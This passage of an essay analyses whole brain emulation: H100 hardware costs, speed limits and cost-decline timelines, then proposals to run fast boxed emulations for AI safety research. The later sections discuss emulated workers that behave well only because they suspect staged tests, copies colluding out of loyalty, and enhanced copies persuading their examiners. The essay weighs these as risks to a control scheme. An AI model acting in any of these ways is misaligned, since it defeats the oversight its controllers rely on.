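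| Frozen, with numbers stored at half precision | 1.7 petabytes | 21,250 | $42,500 |
| Able to learn, low estimate | 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| Able to learn, high estimate | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |

The cheapest version requires modellers to discard or compress about half to two thirds of the data. Many synapses are weak, so this may be possible, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still behave normally afterwards. CerebroSim's whole-brain run supports the rough size of these estimates. It needed at least 4,608 nodes, with about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, although the simulated brain had fewer synapses than a human brain and none of them could learn.

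At $40,000 an hour, an em running in real time would cost $350 million a year, compared with $10,000 a year for the em lawyers in the earlier example. An employer who pays a senior professional $200 an hour would pay 200 times as much for an em of the same person. The supply of chips would also limit the number of ems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 ems if nobody used the chips for anything else.

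AI would be a much cheaper source of labour than ems. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Each copy can also serve many users at once, so customers pay a few cents for a 2,000-word memo that an em might take several hours to write.

Memory also limits how cheaply Hanson's slow retired ems could run. An em on H100s would need as many chips however slowly it ran, unless its owner kept the data in cheaper storage most of the time. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 1.6 petabytes costs about $44 an hour, or 1/900 of the cost of running the em. Cost could therefore fall in proportion to speed down to roughly a thousandth of human speed, but not down to a millionth.

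### Why ten times human speed is too fast for these chips

The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. To run at N times human speed, the computer must finish each step in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron needs about 345 calculations per step. Each chip must therefore do 1.5 billion calculations per step, which takes an H100 about 11 microseconds at its top speed for half-precision numbers.

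| Speed relative to a human | Time available per step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

At five times human speed, the chips have 9 microseconds left to exchange spikes and update synapses. At ten times, they do not have time to finish updating the neurons. An owner with more money could reach that speed with 40,000 chips, each simulating half as many neurons. The em would cost $80,000 an hour, but an hour of its experience would cost the same $8,000 as at five times human speed on 20,000 chips.

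The time messages take to travel between chips sets a stricter limit. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one network link. If every chip had to receive data from the others after every step, an emulation could not run at 100 times human speed, no matter how many chips the owner bought.

Feng and colleagues show that this requirement is too strict. In a brain, spikes take time to travel along axons, and in CerebroSim the average delay is 76 steps. CerebroSim uses this delay to send spikes early, while the processors are still calculating. If spikes between neurons on different chips always took at least a millisecond of brain time, those chips would need to exchange messages only once every ten steps. A single link would then limit the emulation to about 900 times human speed, close to the speed of Hanson's typical em. But just updating the neurons at that speed would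 take about two million H100s, and messages in a network that large would have to cross several links.

Even five times human speed is optimistic for 20,000 chips, because the table ignores how quickly they can fetch data. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the chip has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If neurons fire once a second, a whole brain in real time requires:

170 trillion × 64 bytes ≈ 11 petabytes per second

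The 20,000 chips can move about 60 petabytes per second when the data are in order. But a spike's targets are scattered through memory, and chips typically reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their top rate on scattered data. That gives 6 to 18 petabytes per second, so the em would run at 0.6 to 1.7 times human speed. Removing half the synapses would raise this to between one and three times human speed, while an average firing rate of three spikes per second would instead cut it to a third.

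Feng and colleagues found that memory access was also the main limit on delivering spikes in CerebroSim. Their program sustained 24 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, about 1 per cent of the processors' theoretical maximum. An em on today's chips would probably run near human speed, and would need to use memory much more efficiently to reach five times that speed.

### Special chips, simpler neurons and smaller networks

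These limits apply to chips designed for other work. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought cheap graphics chips might reduce the cost of emulation by several orders of magnitude. The H100 descends from those chips, so the estimate of $40,000 an hour already includes that gain. Further savings would have to come from chips designed for brain models.

Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains, ahead of processing power. A chip that kept each synapse's data next to the circuit that uses it would have to move far less data. Some experimental chips go further and use electrical circuits as neurons. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 runs its neurons about 1,000 times faster than biological ones, but each chip has only 512 of them.

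BrainScaleS-2 is good evidence that artificial neurons can be fast, but weak evidence that a whole brain made of them could be, because connecting 86 billion neurons would still require enormous numbers of chips and very fast links between them. Specialised circuits are also hard to change, so it would be risky to manufacture them before researchers know how much detail an emulation needs.

If simpler neurons were good enough, an em could run faster on ordinary chips. A point neuron needs 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond of brain time, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment version. Updating the neurons would then take at most about 0.13 microseconds per step instead of 11. The hourly cost would hardly change, because the owner would still need the same chips to store the synapses. To make the em cheaper, modellers would have to simplify the synapses or leave many of them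 out.

A more radical approach is distillation, which AI companies use to train a small network to reproduce the output of a large one. Here the em would take the place of the large network, and the small one could learn to match the activity of each brain region, or only what the em says and does. Training on brain regions would be faster if the brain divides neatly into parts, because the em can supply the spikes of every neuron, while speech and movement contain much less information about what produced them.

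If a student needed only Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, 15 H100s could run it for $30 an hour. Together those chips have 1.2 terabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of what the em requires, and nobody knows whether everything important about the person could be stored in that space.

Distilling a few seconds of behaviour is probably much easier than distilling how somebody's memories and beliefs change over a year. The student might need examples that last a year. An em would have to live through each one, which even at five times human speed would take 73 days and cost about $70 million.

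The student would also be only a simulation. Like the network trained on the mouse's visual cortex, it could fail in situations its training never covered. This risk matters most to anyone who needs the copy to keep the original's character.

### How long until an hour costs $20

At around $20 an hour, ems could begin to compete with people in many ordinary jobs. The price would have to fall 2,000-fold from $40,000 an hour, or about 3.3 tenfold falls (log<sub>10</sub> 2,000). The table applies the roadmap's rates of 3.7 years per tenfold fall for supercomputers and 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

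| Starting cost of an hour of experience | Tenfold falls needed | Years at 3.7 each | Years at 6.4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000, if the em runs at five times human speed | 2.6 | 10 | 17 |
| $40,000, in real time | 3.3 | 12 | 21 |
| $125,000, in real time with every synapse | 3.8 | 14 | 24 |

The slower rate fits the record since 2008 much better. The supercomputer trend implied that a million dollars would buy 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second by 2019. At very roughly $30,000 per H100, a million dollars in 2026 buys about 33 chips, which together perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, around 450 times less. The trend for ordinary computers implies about 2.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> for 2026, which is close to the H100 estimate.

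More recent data also support the slower rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, or grows tenfold in seven. At that pace, the fall from $40,000 to $20 would take 23 years. Much of the latest improvement is in multiplying large grids of numbers at low precision, which suits language models but is of little use for the scattered calculations in a brain model.

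Memory may improve even more slowly. The roadmap projected that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years, which would bring an em's cost down to $20 an hour in 16 years. But Epoch AI found that the memory on each chip was doubling only about every four years, or growing tenfold about every 13 years. If memory per dollar improved no faster than that, reaching $20 an hour would take 44 years.

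Cheaper chips would not make ems more competitive with AI, because they would reduce the cost of both. If one em needed as many chips as 1,250 copies of an AI model, it would still cost 1,250 times as much to run as one copy when the price fell to $20 an hour. Narrowing the gap would require hardware designed for emulating brains, or brain models that use much less memory.

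## Fast emulated people working in a box

At these prices, no employer would choose an em over an AI for ordinary work. Some AI safety researchers want ems anyway, because they might trust a copied person with work they would not trust to an AI. They propose to scan a few people with a record of good judgement and run the copies faster than real time in a box. The ems would work out how to make AI safe, or supervise AI systems, before somebody else builds a dangerous one. The box would keep their discoveries from leaking and make the ems harder to steal. It would also limit the harm an em could do if it turned out badly.

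### How the idea developed

Salamon and Shulman imagine a race to build advanced AI. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before its nearest rival. If the leader in AI had the same head start and could run ems at 1,000 times human speed, the ems would experience 4,000 years in which to design safety measures. They also expect ems to speed up whenever computers do. Faster hardware would make an AI harder for humans to follow, but ems sped up by the same hardware would see it running no faster than before.

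They do not expect a world of ems to last. If human researchers can design AI, ems can design it sooner, and the hope is that ems would also do it more carefully. Nick Bostrom raised the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated AI and emulation as two routes to superintelligence, as the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains. Later in the book, he pointed out that developing emulation first would put the world through two dangerous transitions, one to ems and another to AI. He thought ems would probably make the transition to AI safer, but found it very unclear whether they would lower the total risk.

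*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a March 2019 workshop held by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. The workshop included interviews with Sandberg and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By 2023, many people expected advanced AI much sooner than before, and thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could still help. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists three conditions for the strategy to work: advanced AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and that effort must not create new dangers or ethical problems. In May 2024, Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to continue the discussion.

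### Workers, starting points and specimens

Advocates most often want to use ems as fast workers. A small team of ems would do safety research, review what AI systems do, or supply some of the human judgements that companies use to train those systems.

Ems could also be a starting point for superhuman intelligence. Researchers would emulate a person whose aims they accept and enhance the em a little at a time, rather than design a superhuman AI and hope that it has good aims.

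Another proposal uses an emulated person as a specimen of human values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give an AI a precise goal without first writing down everything people value. His method works roughly as follows:

1. Describe a particular person's brain mathematically, in enough detail to determine how that person would think.
2. Describe a simulated setting in which the person has a powerful computer and plenty of time to deliberate.
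3. Define the AI's goal as whatever goal the person would eventually write down.

The AI would estimate what the person would conclude and act on that estimate, so nobody would have to run the simulation. Christiano did not think this was an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

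Cost matters less for a specimen than for a team of workers, because the specimen requires few ems or none. But the method relies on the conclusions a person would reach after very long deliberation in an artificial setting. That person might change in ways nobody outside could predict, and the AI would adopt their conclusions anyway.

### What fifty years of thinking would buy

Suppose a project runs ten ems for a year at $40,000 an hour each. In the left column of the table, the ems run at five times real time, which is optimistic for today's chips. In the right column, the cost per hour of experience is the same, but the ems run at the typical speed in Hanson's book, which is far out of reach.

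| | Five times real time | 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective years for each em | 5 | 1,000 |
| Subjective years for the team | 50 | 10,000 |
| H100 chips | 200,000 | 40 million |
| Cost | $3.5 billion | $700 billion |

Fifty human professionals each working 2,000 hours at $200 an hour would cost $20 million, 1/175 of the cost of the slower team. The extra money buys five years of continuous thought by the same mind within one calendar year. This is most useful for problems that people cannot divide among themselves because each step depends on the one before.

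Much research also has to wait for the outside world. If a project needs W years of thinking and E years of waiting, ems running at N times real time finish it in:

time = W / N + E

The shares in the next table are invented, but they show how quickly waiting limits the gain.

| Task | Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at five times real time | Speed-up at 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
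| Checking a mathematical argument | 100% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Writing and testing software | 80% | 2.8 | 5 |
| Training AI models and studying them | 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| Growing neurons and measuring them | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A lot of AI safety research involves training and studying models. For that work, running the ems at 1,000 times real time would cost 200 times as much as running them at five times, but would speed up the research by only another 20 per cent. A training run that took three months would feel like 15 months to the slower team and 250 years to the faster one. Salamon and Shulman's 4,000 years would therefore be most useful to mathematicians and philosophers, and much less useful to anyone who has to run experiments.

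Supervising AI has a different limit, which is the computing that ems need. The chips for one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An em running at five times real time does the work of five human supervisors. If a company used as much computing for ems as for AI, it would have the equivalent of one human supervisor for every 250 to 500 copies. The ems could still check a sample of the work or review the most important decisions, but human staff could do that too.

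### The cost of a tighter box

Ems in a box need papers, data and experimental results, and outsiders need to read what the ems produce. Restricting the flow of information in either direction makes the box safer but the ems less useful.

Suppose human reviewers check everything before anyone acts on it, and checking takes a tenth as long as writing. Ten ems at five times real time would keep five reviewers busy. At 1,000 times real time, the same ems would need 1,000 reviewers, so a project with five would leave 99.5 per cent of the work unread.

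Some results are easy to check. Software can verify a formal proof, for example, so reviewers do not need to trust its author. But the project could give such problems to a boxed AI for a small fraction of the price. Ems would be worth their cost mainly for work that outsiders cannot verify, such as judging whether a new AI is safe to release. The proposal therefore depends on the ems being trustworthy, however secure the box is.

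### Whether a copied person stays trustworthy

Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to create software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". This could mean that an em would have human motives, or that it would act in humanity's interest. An accurate em would have human motives, but tyrants had them too, so it might still act against humanity's interest. The project needs people who will act well with extraordinary power, and decent behaviour in ordinary life is only partial evidence that someone will.

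An imperfect copy may not have the original's character. In a 2026 memo, djbinder warns that scanning somebody might produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane. Obvious madness might be less dangerous than a subtle change, because the staff would notice it and stop. A copy that was slightly more reckless than the original could seem normal to old friends in conversation and still make worse decisions when it mattered.

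Life in the box could also change an accurate copy. Each em in the slower team would spend five subjective years with the same nine colleagues, while the longest space flight by one person lasted about 14 months. An hour's phone call with somebody outside would last five hours for the em. At 1,000 times real time, a one-minute answer from outside would take the em almost 17 hours to hear. Each em would also live for ten centuries, longer than any human mind has lasted.

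Salamon and Shulman describe one remedy, which is to save an em in a good state and restart it from there. Suppose, for illustration, that an em has a 1 per cent chance each subjective year of adopting aims the project would reject. Over the slower team's fifty years, the chance of at least one such change is about 40 per cent. Restarting every em once a subjective year would not lower this chance, since the team would still live through fifty years, but no changed em would stay in place for more than a year. The restarted ems would forget what they had learned and have to rely on notes, some of which a changed em might have written.

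Saved states also allow tests that nobody could run on a human employee. The staff could put the same em into a staged situation hundreds of times, vary the details and compare its choices. If it behaved well in 300 independent trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in such situations was below about 1 per cent. At $8,000 per hour of experience, 300 trials of one subjective day each would cost about $58 million.

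Repeated testing is probably the best way to address the worry about copying errors. It is less reassuring about how an em would handle power, because an em that knows about staged temptations may behave well only because it suspects a test. The staff also cannot test situations that nobody has thought of.

The ems could also check one another's work, but copies of one person are poor checks on each other. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous plan. If they make mistakes independently, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. Three fresh copies of one reviewer might all make the same mistake and approve it one time in ten. They might also put loyalty to each other first, like the self-sacrificing groups of copies Shulman describes. Copies of different people would be better reviewers, although a mistake in the rules for modelling synapses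 could affect them all. Copies of one person also become more independent as their experiences diverge, but then testing one reveals less about the others.

These safeguards do not protect the world from whoever controls the box. Salamon and Shulman note that a "Big Brother" could use restarts to keep an em's goals the way he wanted. He could also discard every copy that objected to an order, until only the docile workers Caplan expects were left.

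Enhancing ems would further weaken the case for trusting them. Salamon and Shulman warn that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". Researchers who did not understand how a brain works could still try random changes and keep the ones that raised test scores, but this would select for ability and leave motives to chance. An unenhanced copy could examine each new version before the next step. This precaution is sensible at first, but would become less reliable as the enhanced em got better at persuading its examiner.

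djbinder also doubts that even accurate ems would be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can see more of a language model's internal states and will have put much more effort into testing it. The point about internal states is weak. The owner of an em could record every simulated neuron, and in neither case does having the data mean understanding them. An em's main advantage is that people have long experience of human ambition, boredom and loyalty, and know some of the warning signs. That experience is useful only if the copy is accurate and its life in the box is enough like a human life.

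### What the project would owe its ems

Many of these safeguards would wrong a human employee. The staff would deceive the ems, erase months of their lives and refuse to let them leave with dangerous knowledge. Salamon and Shulman acknowledge that moral objections might prevent such a system.

Because the scan kills the volunteer, the volunteer has to consent beforehand. The agreement could cover staged tests, restarts and a fixed term of work. The em would wake up remembering this agreement, but it might reasonably want to withdraw after two years in the box, and a fair contract would let it stop. If the project could not safely release the em, it could at least offer to pause it until its secrets no longer mattered.

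The philosopher Robert Long argued at the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans. An em that behaved like a person might still not be conscious, but a project that relied on its ems having human loyalty and conscience would have little excuse for assuming they could not suffer.

These questions would arise with animals first. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. On this view, every failed attempt at a mouse emulation might be an animal in distress. Researchers could block the simulated pain signals, except when they needed to test whether the model handled pain correctly.

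Failed human emulations would be a much more serious problem. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to end life support for a biological person, it would be wrong to shut down an emulation in the same condition. Developers might therefore accumulate "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. Keeping one running in real time would cost about $350 million a year, while storing it would cost less than $400,000, so developers would be strongly tempted to pause it. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also raised the option of storing such an emulation indefinitely. A paused emulation would not suffer, but its friends and family would continue to age.

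How much an em loses when it is deleted depends on the age of the saved copy used to restore it. It might lose only a week, but if the copy was made before it spent five subjective years in the box, it loses the memories and friendships of those years, and perhaps its reasons for wanting to leave.

According to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations might have a right to run in real time, so that they could take part in ordinary society. If they do, the project could run them faster only with their continuing consent.

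Chomanski (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. This applies especially to ems in a box, because they cannot hide from whoever controls the computer and may have no way to ask for help. A law could require independent inspectors who can speak to the ems in private and stop the project. But each inspector would also have access to the box and its secrets, so protecting the ems this way would conflict with keeping the box closed.

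### Too late and too expensive

djbinder's memo rejects all three uses, mostly because of timing and cost. As workers, ems would probably arrive at least a year after AI that could do all non-physical work, and would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a human professional. Ems might reassure a public that distrusted AI, but human supervisors with AI tools could do that without anybody having to die in a scanner.

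Starting with an em and enhancing it would require everyone to stop improving AI systems that were already better than the em and easier to improve. Ems would probably also come too late to provide evidence about human values for the decisions they were supposed to inform. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. djbinder adds that long reflection is the hardest kind of thinking to emulate, speed up and check. The timing objection is weaker against Christiano's method, which doesn't require building an em, but an AI would still need an accurate model of the person to estimate what they would conclude.

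The memo allows one exception. If the world recognised the danger and halted AI development, there might be time to build ems and use them. To estimate what early funding would add, djbinder supposes that the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month, that ems take T months to build, and that the funding brings them forward by Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the halt collapses after the new date but before the old one:

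chance ≈ h × Δ × e<sup>−hT</sup>

This chance is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the halt lasts on average as long as it takes to build ems. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, it is about 0.9 per cent. djbinder lowers it to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The memo then assumes a 10 per cent chance that ems would be useful, a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow a halt in that case, and a 10-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if ems arrived in time:

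0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

That is the estimated benefit of spending $100 million on emulation now, not the value of ems themselves. Both 10 per cent chances are guesses. If a halt lasted for decades, ems would arrive in time even without the money, and could still be very useful.

The 12-month building time also depends on superintelligent AI doing all the non-physical work. If the halt came before such AI existed, emulation might take 20 years. To have the same chance of making a difference, the $100 million would then have to make ems arrive six months sooner. Early research might achieve more then, because no AI would soon redo it. If the halt came after such AI existed, governments would have to let AI help build ems while preventing anyone from using it to build more dangerous AI.

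Salamon and Shulman had already suggested something like this later halt. A partly controlled AI would help create emulations, which would then design more advanced AI. This answers the objection that AI will arrive before ems, but only if the first AI is safe enough to trust with the scans and the models.

Some speakers at the 2023 workshop hoped that emulation could come much sooner. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse could take less than a year and cost less than $100 million, but the cheapest one-year scan described above would need microscopes costing at least $2.8 billion.

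Another group at the workshop proposed a way to avoid much of the neuroscience. For about $10 million, researchers would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train an artificial network on the recordings to behave like the mouse, and compare the network with a scan of the mouse's connectome. A human version might be cheap enough to answer the objection about cost. However, a network fitted mainly to someone's past behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and the recordings would not show how that person behaves during years in a box with responsibility for the world's most dangerous technology.
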